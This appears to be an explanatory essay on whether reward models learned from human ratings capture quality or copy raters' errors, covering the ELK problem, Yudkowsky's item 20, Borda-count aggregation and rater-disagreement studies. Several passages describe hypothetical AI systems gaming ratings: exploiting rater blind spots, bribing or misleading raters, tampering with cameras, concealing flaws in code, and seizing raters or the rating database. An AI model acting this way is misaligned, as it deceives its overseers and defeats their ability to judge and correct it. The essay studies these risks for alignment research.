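Pretraining may also give reward models associations between concepts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what the training text says about AI affects how aligned the resulting model is, and questions the assumption that pretraining leaves a model fairly neutral, with its values coming from later training. If reward models inherit associations in the same way, the concept of helpfulness that the labels pick out may already be mixed up with, say, sounding confident.

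### Reasoning with a concept or about a rater

Suppose a response supports a false claim with a detailed citation to an article that doesn't exist, and raters rarely check citations. A reward model could use its own knowledge to judge the response's accuracy and give it a low score, or it could predict what a rater will think and give it a high one. In the comments on his dialogue, Davis calls the first method "reasoning with" human concepts and the second "reasoning about" the human, a distinction he takes from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The two methods give the same answer on pairs that raters judge correctly.

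Simplicia thinks pretraining makes the first more likely. People who write about medicine or cookery mostly use concepts to describe the world, so a network that learns to predict their writing learns to use those concepts similarly. Preference training comes later and changes the network comparatively little. She grants that GPT-4 can suggest bribing a rater when asked how to get high ratings, but says that being able to describe a strategy is different from using it.

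Doomimir answers that the second method, predicting the rater, is just as easy to learn. Raters' habits are simple and predictable, and people describe such habits all over the internet, so pretraining makes them easier to exploit. The preference loss also favours predicting the rater, because it measures only how well the scores predict raters' choices.

A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that quality and rater approval point to the same response on 95% of pairs, and that raters choose the response they approve of 80% of the time. Only the other 5% of pairs can distinguish the two explanations, and their labels favour approval. A learner that followed Bayes' rule and began 1,000 times more confident in quality than in approval would switch to approval after about 170 labels, or about 330 if it began a million times more confident. Preference datasets contain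 tens of thousands of labels, so pretraining that initially favours quality won't stop the network from learning approval if approval is among the concepts it can easily use.

Simplicia's best reply is that networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners. She thinks the details of training, including pretraining, regularisation and early stopping, strongly affect which function a network learns. A network that starts with a good concept of helpfulness will already predict most labels well, and training may stop before it learns the exceptions.

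Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, makes a related objection in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She discusses whether a powerful policy would "play the training game", meaning that it would work out what earns reward and do that. She says that anyone who expects otherwise is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the optimum, and she would want researchers to make many successful predictions of that kind first. Her objection also applies to reward models, even though they don't plan to earn reward, because optimists are predicting that training will stop short of the scores that best fit the labels, and that the difference will bring the scores closer to true quality.

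This is the most important of the empirical bets, and researchers can test it on questions that the network answers correctly and most raters get wrong. If the reward model scores the raters' wrong answers higher, it has learned to predict their approval. If larger models do so more often, pretraining is helping reward models predict approval instead of quality. The commenter playing Doomimir had heard that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more, but offered mostly anecdotes. Weak-to-strong experiments, in which a capable model learns from a weaker one's labels, provide more direct evidence.

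### Judging is easier than producing

Raters compare many responses they couldn't have written, and optimists think they can still judge them. Leike calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His examples include formal problems, where most computer scientists believe that finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. He also gives everyday examples, such as comparing two smartphones, which takes far less skill than building a better one.

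Theory supports the principle only in the formal examples, and that theory rests on an unproven conjecture. For advice, prose and software, the principle is an assumption about people. InstructGPT offers some support, since its reward model was much smaller than the largest policy it scored. But that result concerns how well a network predicts raters' judgments, and the principle has to hold for the raters themselves.

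Judging a response can also be easier than writing it and still be too hard for a rater with only a few minutes, who then judges how good the response looks. The commenter playing Doomimir gives the examples of a falsehood that most people believe, citations that nobody has time to check, and a recommendation like leaded petrol, which works well at first but does its harm over decades.

Judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. Another commenter imagines a policy that writes software and loses reward for each security hole the reviewer finds. Once the policy is more skilled than the reviewer, the reward no longer distinguishes software with no holes from software with holes the reviewer can't see. The reviewer has to rule out every possible mistake, because a single one can leave a hole.

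OpenAI's plan, as Leike described it, included AI systems that help people evaluate. If an assistant points to the faulty line, the reviewer only has to confirm the fault, which restores much of the advantage that judging work has over producing it. The plan depends on the assistant finding and reporting the faults that matter. Developers could test the principle that judging is easier than producing by comparing ordinary raters, with and without assistance, against experts who have days to investigate. If raters agree with the experts less as policies become more capable, even with assistance, the principle fails for the more capable policies, where developers most need it to hold.

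### The policy stays near its starting point

A reward model can be badly wrong about strange text without harm if the policy never writes such text. Simplicia relies on the KL penalty to keep the policy from writing it. She expects training on human ratings to make a policy somewhat more flattering, but thinks the penalty should keep it from threatening or bribing raters, because that would take it much further from where it started. As evidence, she cites the summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which only light optimisation helped.

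The mathematics gives this argument less support than one might hope. If some kind of response makes up a share q of the starting policy's output and a share p of the trained policy's, then

KL divergence ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The table gives the largest share p that this allows. For scale, picking the best of 64 samples produces a KL divergence of about 3.

| Share under the starting policy | Largest share at KL 1 | At KL 3 | At KL 10 |
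|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 53% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 26% | 76% |

A policy would reach these limits only if it used its whole allowance on that one kind of response. Its actual behaviour depends on the scores. For the ideal policy with β at 0.1, a scoring error of 1.4 points multiplies a response's odds by about a million. The penalty therefore rules out text that the starting policy essentially never writes, but protects much less against text that is merely rare. A later comment under the dialogue makes the same point about Simplicia's example. The web contains plenty of threats and promises, so a model trained on it doesn't assign them a near-zero probability.

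The case then depends on the empirical assumption that the starting policy seldom writes responses the reward model badly overrates, and that training doesn't push the policy towards them. The summarisation result supports this for light optimisation, but the commenter playing Doomimir objects that the experiment also used raters' opinions to measure success. It could reveal whether the policy had exploited the reward model's mistakes about raters, but not whether it had exploited the raters' own mistakes. It would be evidence against the assumption if raters preferred a lightly optimised policy to the original while fact-checkers or software tests found that its answers had got worse.

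### New labels correct the failures that appear

Finally, developers don't have to get the reward model right the first time. Simplicia gives the example of a video-game policy that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the policy could still run to the right, because running right and reaching the coin had coincided throughout training. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Relabelling pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one should similarly correct a reward model that has learned to score answers by their length.

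Leike is likewise optimistic partly because researchers can improve their methods over repeated, measurable rounds. Pope and Belrose argue that AI makes such rounds unusually easy, because developers can run an experiment many times, reset the system's memory in between, and read or change any of its weights. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist, replies in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the weights is very different from understanding what goes on in them, and that the research meant to close this gap is slow. That gap hardly matters in the coin example, because anyone watching the game could see what had gone wrong.

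Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that particular failure, and expects thousands more like it inside language models. Simplicia says such mismatches still have to show up in behaviour under some conditions. But someone also has to recognise them as failures. If raters can't tell that a citation is invented, they will reward it again in another round of labelling.

Byrnes objects instead that Pope and Belrose's arguments apply only to systems trained much as language models are now. An AI system that keeps learning while it works would change during an experiment, so developers couldn't repeat the experiment under the same conditions. Belrose denies that the arguments are so limited and says developers could include such learning in their experiments. The dispute matters less for reward models because developers normally hold their weights fixed during scoring and can present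 the same pair as often as they like.

The remaining assumption is that new labels can correct errors of judgement as well as reliance on surface cues. To check this, developers would need answers from a source more accurate than their raters. If the reward model agreed with raters more after each round but became no more accurate against those answers, the new labels would be correcting only the failures that raters could already see.

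## The case that a faithful reward model copies its raters' errors

The pessimistic case is that a reward model that learns to predict its raters well will also predict their mistakes. Better learning would not correct those mistakes, and neither would new labels if the raters keep making them.

The best-known version is item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI systems much more capable than people would kill everyone. The item is one dense paragraph, which comes down to four steps:

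1. Human raters make systematic errors, regular enough to describe briefly and to predict.
2. Whatever predicts their ratings best also predicts these errors.
3. A reward model that learns perfectly from ratings therefore gives high scores to the responses that raters wrongly like.
4. An AI system that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the raters.

Step 1 is the empirical premise, and it requires that some of raters' mistakes are not careless slips. This is true, but we don't know how many kinds of response most raters misjudge, or how badly.

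Step 2 needs hardly any evidence, because it follows from the loss. Suppose one response cites an article that doesn't exist, the other is plain and accurate, and 70% of raters choose the invented citation. A reward model that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on such pairs. One that favours the accurate response, and so predicts 30%, has an average loss of 0.95. No prediction gives a lower average loss than 70%, however capable the network is, so Yudkowsky calls this a fact "about the environment, not the optimizer".

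Step 3 follows from step 2, but step 4 also requires that there be lethal outcomes raters would rate highly, and a system able to find them and bring them about. Yudkowsky assumes such a system, since his whole list is about one. In item 20 he describes what would happen if a system did end up maximising ratings. He doesn't claim that training on ratings would produce a system that does this, and in item 16 he argues that training on a loss function does not make a system pursue that loss, much as people invented contraception even though evolution selected them for having descendants.

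### Predicting the label or judging the video

Davis's distinction between reasoning with human concepts and reasoning about the human comes from Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization". Christiano imagines two video-labelling systems that learned from human labels. One predicts the label a person would give. The other has its own model of how descriptions relate to videos, roughly as a human brain does. Both output "apple" when shown a video of an apple.

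Now suppose the video contains only a line of text offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. Some people would take the money, so the system that predicts people's labels may output "apple". The other system should not, because the video contains no apple. The difference matters most when someone searches for the videos with the highest apple score. If the label predictor assigns the scores, a powerful enough search would find bribes, along with anything else that makes people give the wrong label.

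Bribes here represent subtler ways to influence a rater. The commenter who wrote as Doomimir under Davis's dialogue points out that a rater knows a language model is unlikely to pay, so promising a bribe works badly and misleading the rater works better.

Christiano thought that a search for the shortest program would tend to find the label predictor, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find the system that judges the video itself. A short program can work out a person's behaviour from scratch by running for an enormous number of steps, but a circuit needs a component for each operation, so it would have to be very large to do the same. Reward models are more like circuits, since they do a limited amount of computation on each response. That is somewhat reassuring about elaborate simulations of raters, but a rule such as "raters like citations" needs no simulation and would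 fit in a very small circuit.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and returned to the problem there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions. A planning algorithm then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The network may well represent the tampering internally, because it has to predict what the cameras will show, but people see only a pleasing video.

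The proposed remedy is a second network, the reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor knows, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault (ARC's running example). People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to answer correctly. This training could produce a direct translator, which finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would answer.

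| Situation | Diamond still there? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows a thief taking the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If training contains only situations like the top two, the person is never fooled and both reporters match every label. Their training loss is the same, and a million more labels of this kind would not change that. The developer gets whichever reporter the network learns more easily. If the picture trick does appear in training and the person falls for it, the label "yes" raises the direct translator's loss. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on answers that contain the questioner's mistakes teaches the AI to say what the questioner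 believes, while training on answers with no mistakes does not favour telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

Developers can avoid this only with better information. If someone opens the vault and labels the trick "no", that label counts against a reporter that simulates a person watching the video, but not against one that simulates a person who has also opened the vault. The second reporter will still be wrong about tricks that such a person would miss.

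The obvious fix is to penalise whatever distinguishes a human simulator from a direct translator. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for such ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describe why one family of them fails. These proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more truthful. This counterexample matters most where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

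These arguments show that a bad reporter is possible, not that it is likely. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, says that the center looks for solutions that hold in the worst case. One plausible way to fail is therefore enough for the center to reject a proposal, but a developer also wants to know how often networks fail that way.

A reward model is in much the same position as the reporter, or a slightly worse one, because ordinary preference data contains many pairs that fooled the rater. Later work has tried to avoid depending on the labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) looks for patterns in a network's activations (its internal signals) that indicate the truth even when the output is false. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* proposes that people supervise how a model generalises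 to new questions, but describes itself as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Small errors everywhere, large errors somewhere

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that he could not see why item 20 on Yudkowsky's list should be lethal. He reasoned that a reward model trained on biased labels would be wrong in some places, and that people would lose some value in those places.

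Wentworth thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data is nearly right. He claims that ratings are sometimes spectacularly far from what people want. He says a reward model would be fine if its errors were small everywhere.

A short calculation supports him. Let q be quality and r the score, on the same scale, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any response. Let y₁ be the response with the highest score and y₂ the one with the highest quality. Then

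q(y₁) ≥ r(y₁) − ε ≥ r(y₂) − ε ≥ q(y₂) − 2ε

If the score is never off by more than ε, choosing the highest-scoring response loses at most 2ε of quality, however many responses the developer searches. A small average error gives no such guarantee, because the developer may end up choosing one of the few responses with a large error. The bound only requires that the score not overrate the chosen response or underrate the best one by more than ε, so a reward model can be very wrong about how bad a terrible response is without doing harm, as long as that response isn't chosen. Wentworth allows for a similar exception.

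Wentworth's view requires a region where the measure's error is large, but that region can be familiar. Tyre offers an apparent counterexample from when he was 20 and tried to read as many pages a day as possible. He ended up reading light, quick books, which are not exotic, so this looks like an ordinary imperfect measure going wrong. But the bound fails here because page count overrates light books by a lot.

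Wentworth gives everyday cases of people misjudging their own experience. For example, he might spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but queues would make up perhaps 30% of his memory of it. He says these cases are illustrations from memory. They show that people's ratings of their own happiness can be far off, but they are less informative about ratings of summaries or computer code, because the rater has the text in front of them.

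Tyre's main reply is that a large enough set of examples might suffice. Suppose he gave a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics and reading on a rainy day, along with edge cases and near misses like going camping and hating it. The AI wouldn't learn his exact concept of happiness, but he doesn't have an exact one. He compares the task to enclosing a volume rather than hitting a point. With enough examples, the data might constrain every dimension that matters, and the remaining variation might be harmless. He wouldn't mind if the AI's idea of happiness included people running as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it included beings that act happy and feel nothing.

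Tyre's own example shows a problem with the reply. Labels can constrain a dimension only if it varies in the data and the labeller can see it vary. His labels could not separate happy people from perfect imitations with no inner life, since he would call both happy. Likewise, a trillion preference labels from raters who never check citations would teach a reward model that it makes no difference whether a cited article exists.

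Wentworth objects on different grounds. He expects the AI to form a reasonable concept of happiness, and thinks it could do so without any labels. If the AI pursued that concept, he thinks things might turn out all right. But wherever happiness and high ratings differ in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so he expects training to select for pursuing ratings. When Tyre asks whether raters who knew everything would solve the problem, Wentworth says that roughly speaking they might. But happiness and high ratings would then coincide throughout training, so the AI could learn to pursue either one, as in the top two rows of ARC's example.

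### Whether errors are as easy to learn as quality

Step 2 is about the best possible predictor of ratings. A real reward model predicts them less accurately, so it matters which part of the raters' behaviour it learns first.

Reward models can probably learn to copy many rater errors more easily than they can learn to judge quality. A hurried rater may give credit for an invented citation without checking that the article exists. A model can reproduce that score just by detecting a citation, but scoring it correctly also requires information about which articles exist. Other errors of oversight are similar, since the model can copy them without learning the check the rater skipped. If the model already has the needed information from pretraining, correct scoring becomes easier to learn, but not easier than copying the error.

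Other errors are harder to learn. Suppose reviewers catch obvious security holes in a program but miss subtle ones. To predict their labels, a network must learn which holes the reviewers miss, which is harder than learning that all holes are bad. If such errors affect few pairs, learning them barely reduces the training loss. For example, if the 70% error from the citation example affected 2% of pairs, learning it would lower the average loss by about 0.007 and raise accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. By comparison, when raters favour one response 73% of the time, no model can get the loss below about 0.58. Since networks learn common patterns first, a short training run might well leave such an error unlearned, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice whether the network had learned it.

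Tyre makes a related point, that his optimism depends on how far the AI generalises. He hopes that an AI penalised for stabbing people and for shooting them learns that violating people's bodies is bad. An AI that generalises less than that learns only a list of forbidden acts, while one that generalises more learns that the penalties all come from the rating process, and avoids only what raters would catch. He suggests that the AI might stop between the two, because early in training it would have no detailed model of how the ratings come about.

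A reward model could similarly learn that accuracy is good and stop training before it learns which inaccuracies raters miss. This seems plausible for rare, intricate errors but less likely for common, simple ones. Item 20 is therefore better supported for crude biases than for the subtle blind spots that a very capable policy might exploit, unless the reward model also becomes more capable and trains for longer.

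### Costly or catastrophic

Wentworth explains how wrong ratings could kill people by describing a powerful AI system that pursues its own idea of the rating process. It might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the software and fill the database with approvals. Tyre objects that training would penalise such behaviour heavily. Wentworth answers that an AI that understood its training would leave simulated raters alone, because the real raters watching would mark it down for seizing them. Once it could seize the real raters too, nobody could mark it down.

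These arguments concern a policy with goals and a great deal of power. A reward model with fixed weights gives the same score to the same response whatever happens to the raters. Its errors do damage only through the responses that a policy writes or a developer selects, so the damage depends on what those responses can affect. A reward model that overrates insecure code might lead to a serious data breach. Concluding that it would lead to extinction requires further premises about the policy, which can't be derived from facts about the reward model.

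Commenters on the dialogue also dispute, in more mathematical terms, how much harm heavy optimisation does. One commenter, who had proved theorems on the question with Drake Thomas, writes the score as quality plus error. If the two are independent and follow the same normal distribution, half of the gain in score is on average a real gain in quality, however far the selection goes, so a response that scores six points above average is on average three points better. If the error has heavier tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the selected responses are about as good as responses picked at random.

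That would waste effort, but it wouldn't be catastrophic. Results would be much worse than random only if the responses that the reward model overrates were also unusually bad. Another commenter objects to the assumption of independence, which does look weak. When a program conceals its failures, the concealment both earns it an undeserved score and makes it harmful. The first commenter accepts that independence is probably the weakest part of the theorems.

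Another commenter suspects that the two sides have different amounts of optimisation in mind. The optimists persuade him about systems trained roughly as ChatGPT was, but not about systems that find new information for themselves. This seems right, and it is consistent with item 20, which is about a system that learns and maximises ratings perfectly. When a system does only a limited search over ordinary text, the harm from copied errors varies with the task.

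### Correcting for what the rater believed

If raters' errors are predictable, developers might be able to correct them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved because the hand seemed to grasp a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could infer that they were approving of grasping, and reward only actual grasping.

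Lang and Forré assume that a person values certain features of behaviour and adds them up. In simplified form:

rating = sum over features of (strength the rater believes) × (value to the rater)

quality = sum over features of (actual strength) × (value to the rater)

If the developer knows what the rater believed about each response, the developer can treat the ratings as equations, solve them for the unknown values, and apply those values to the actual features.

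One of their examples is a code reviewer who cares whether code is valid, whether it is simple and whether it has a security vulnerability. The version here is slightly simplified, with ratings added for illustration.

| Code | What it contains | What the reviewer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, with a hidden vulnerability | Valid | 3 |
| B | Valid and simple | Valid and simple | 4 |
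| C | Valid, with an obvious vulnerability | Valid, with a vulnerability | −2 |

From A and B alone, the developer can work out that validity is worth 3 and simplicity 1, but not the value of a vulnerability, v, because the reviewer never believed there was one. Even a reward function that gives vulnerabilities a positive value would fit these ratings. Adding C determines v, since 3 + v = −2 gives v = −5. The quality of A is therefore 3 − 5 = −2, although the reviewer rated it 3. An ordinary reward model trained on the same ratings would learn to score A at 3 and C at −2, and so to score vulnerabilities that reviewers miss above those they notice.

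The general condition is that any change in the feature values that alters the quality of some possible behaviour must also change at least one rating. This holds if what the rater believed about the responses can be combined to reproduce every actual combination of features. The rater can therefore be wrong about many responses, provided they recognise each important feature often enough in others. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill a gap. If the developer knew that reviewers dislike a vulnerability exactly as much as some other fault they do notice, C would be unnecessary. But if nobody ever notices a certain kind of flaw, and nothing else is known about its value, the developer can't learn from the ratings how much people would mind it.

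In practice, it is hard to know what the rater believed. Someone or something has to find the vulnerability in A to learn that the reviewer missed it, and a developer who could do that reliably would have less need of the method. Lang and Forré accept that exact models of belief are unrealistic. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity, and they suggest building one from the internal features of large pretrained networks. The proposal is theoretical, with worked examples, so it is not yet known whether such features are good enough.

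The method also treats every rating as the rater's real values applied to possibly mistaken beliefs. A rater who prefers long answers may believe they are more thorough, or may simply enjoy them. The correction would remove the preference for length in the first case and preserve it in the second. The developer has to decide which case applies before the equations are useful.

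## The case that there is no single quality to recover

On a third view, there is often no single quality for labels to measure, because raters want different things and some work out what they want only when asked. If one rater likes a brief answer and another likes a thorough one, neither has made a mistake, and more labels won't show which answer is better. The optimistic and pessimistic cases both assume that there is such a quality, and they differ over how badly raters misjudge it.

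Developers can remove some of the disagreement between raters by setting a standard, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first. Where the instructions don't resolve a disagreement, training still resolves it in some way, because the reward model has to give each response one score.

### How training combines different raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the rater's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's labels, but the instructions a rater was following can also be hidden context. They proved that training with the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is how often, on average, raters choose it when comparing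 it with each of the others.

The proof starts from a property of the best-fitting scores. For each response A, the win probabilities that the scores predict add up to the actual ones:

sum over other responses of σ(r(A) − r(other)) = sum over other responses of the share choosing A

If we add one half to both sides, to count a comparison of A with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of A's score, whichever response A is. So a response with a larger total on the right must have a higher score.

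Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share choosing it over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The best-fitting scores put B first, 0.31 points ahead of A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. If the developer leaves C out of the data, A comes first by 0.41 points, even though the raters' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

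A beats both of the others head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among Borda count's known failures that it can pass over such an option. This may not be a failure here, because B is everyone's first or second choice while 40% of raters put A last, so B might be the better compromise. But a developer who simply trains a reward model has not weighed these arguments and may not know there was a choice to make.

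The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a finite set of responses, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a network that can give each response any score. Comparing some pairs more often than others can change the result. In the example, A comes first again if each pair that includes C gets less than half as many labels as the pair of A and B. The ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on how often raters compared them with a bad one.

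Real reward models have few labels per pair and must score similar responses similarly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space. So the theorem is better read as describing a tendency than an exact ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this tendency in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 up was worth twice its number to half of the raters and nothing to the rest, so its average value was still its number. Borda count ranks these divisive options level with options worth only 0.35 to 0.45 to everyone, and the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

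### What comparisons leave out

Borda count does rank responses by their average value to raters if individual raters' departures from the average behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response. If they don't, no method that uses only comparisons is guaranteed to find the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In one, half of the raters find B three points better than A and half find it one point worse, so B is better by one point on average. In the other, half find B one point better and half find it three points worse, so B is worse by one point on average. Both populations produce the same labels, half favouring each response.

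Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns from their labels to score such information lower. As a result, poorer students miss advice they badly need, while most users avoid only a small annoyance. Giving strong preferences more weight would fix this case, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

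Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Raters paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but a company or campaign that wanted to influence a chatbot might.

### How often raters disagree

How much this matters depends on how often raters actually differ. The table gives some published agreement rates. The early text-writing figures come from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the figures for summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, and the figure for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset from Wu. The last row comes from *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models.

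| Task | Who agreed | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early text-writing tasks, four options | Two researchers | about 60% | 25% |
| Early text-writing tasks, four options | Researcher and rater | 38% or 46% | 25% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, two options | Two raters | 72% | 50% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, two options | Two researchers | 73% | 50% |
| HH-RLHF chatbot responses, two options | Researcher and rater | 63% | 50% |
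| Social conversations, four labels | All three raters | 39% | 6% |

Raters agree well above chance in every row, but well short of always. An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the disagreements come from mistakes or from differences of taste. Two raters would agree 72% of the time if each picked the better summary 83% of the time and made random mistakes otherwise, or if all raters had the same view of 44% of pairs and were evenly divided over the rest.

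Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority label of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 78% if the disagreements were random mistakes that researchers made as often as raters, and stayed at 72% if tastes were evenly divided. The rise is therefore evidence against evenly divided tastes, but a lasting minority taste could also have produced it. They also found that researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. People may therefore be able to settle most disagreements about summaries by talking, unless the researchers simply gave way to each other.

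### Disagreement with a pattern

Chatbot responses seem to divide people more. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose public versions had only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

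The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. It is hard to call a preference for either response a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences rather than errors.

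This is good evidence that disagreement has a pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern comes from stable tastes. The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text. If two answers are about equally good and differ mainly in length, the raters may be choosing almost at random, and a researcher reading the answers will still attribute the disagreement to length. Asking the same raters again later would help to distinguish stable tastes from random choices.

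The pattern also means a preference for length isn't always an error or a response to a surface cue. Some users want more detail, and for them length is part of what makes an answer better.

### People who were asked about values

Most preference datasets include little information about their raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected this information for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held up to six conversations on topics they chose. Some conversations were unrestricted, while others had to touch on the participant's values or on something controversial where they lived.

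Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good, and the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would matter less. Every rating links to the participant's profile, so a reward model can use the rater's identity.

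In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, their ratings averaged 54 and varied widely in both directions. Model rankings also depended on who was rating. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

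In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because an average model would win 25% of the time and some of the variation must be noise. Kirk and colleagues also chose topics on which they expected people to disagree, so PRISM shows how far people can differ over value-laden questions, but not how often they differ over ordinary requests.

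### Choices that raters didn't notice changing

The other half of the view is that raters partly form their preferences when someone asks for them. Wu tested this before the label-corruption experiment, with 50 participants who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and were asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response they had rejected.

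Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

| What the written reason matched | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the swap | 9% |
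| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 21% |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% |

The study shows that a written reason is poor evidence of why someone made a choice. In a fifth of the swapped trials, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and in over a third their reasons would have suited almost any response. Language models sorted the reasons, and Wu checked the sorting by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain. Developers who collect explanations to check their labels still have reason to be wary of those explanations.

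The study shows much less about the choices themselves. Participants had already chosen before the swap, and in ordinary labelling the platform would have recorded that choice correctly, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. Participants were not asked to choose again, and Wu leaves the stability of their choices over time to future work. Someone can have a good reason for preferring one text and still not notice a moment later that it has been swapped, after reading a dozen similar ones. In a third of the swapped trials, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

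Wu also cites an older study that bears more directly on choosing, a 1977 report by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. People comparing four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position. Because the pairs were identical, this preference can't have reflected a difference in quality. Shuffling the order of responses turns a preference for the right-hand side into random label error, but it doesn't remove influences that are the same for every rater, such as the wording of the question.

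### Answers that are better for nearly everyone

The natural reply is that many tasks have better and worse answers, whatever people's tastes. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the correct number. The theory partly supports this reply. If every rater prefers B to C, Borda count always ranks B higher, because any rater who prefers C to some other response also prefers B to it. In the three-response example, B beats C regardless of A.

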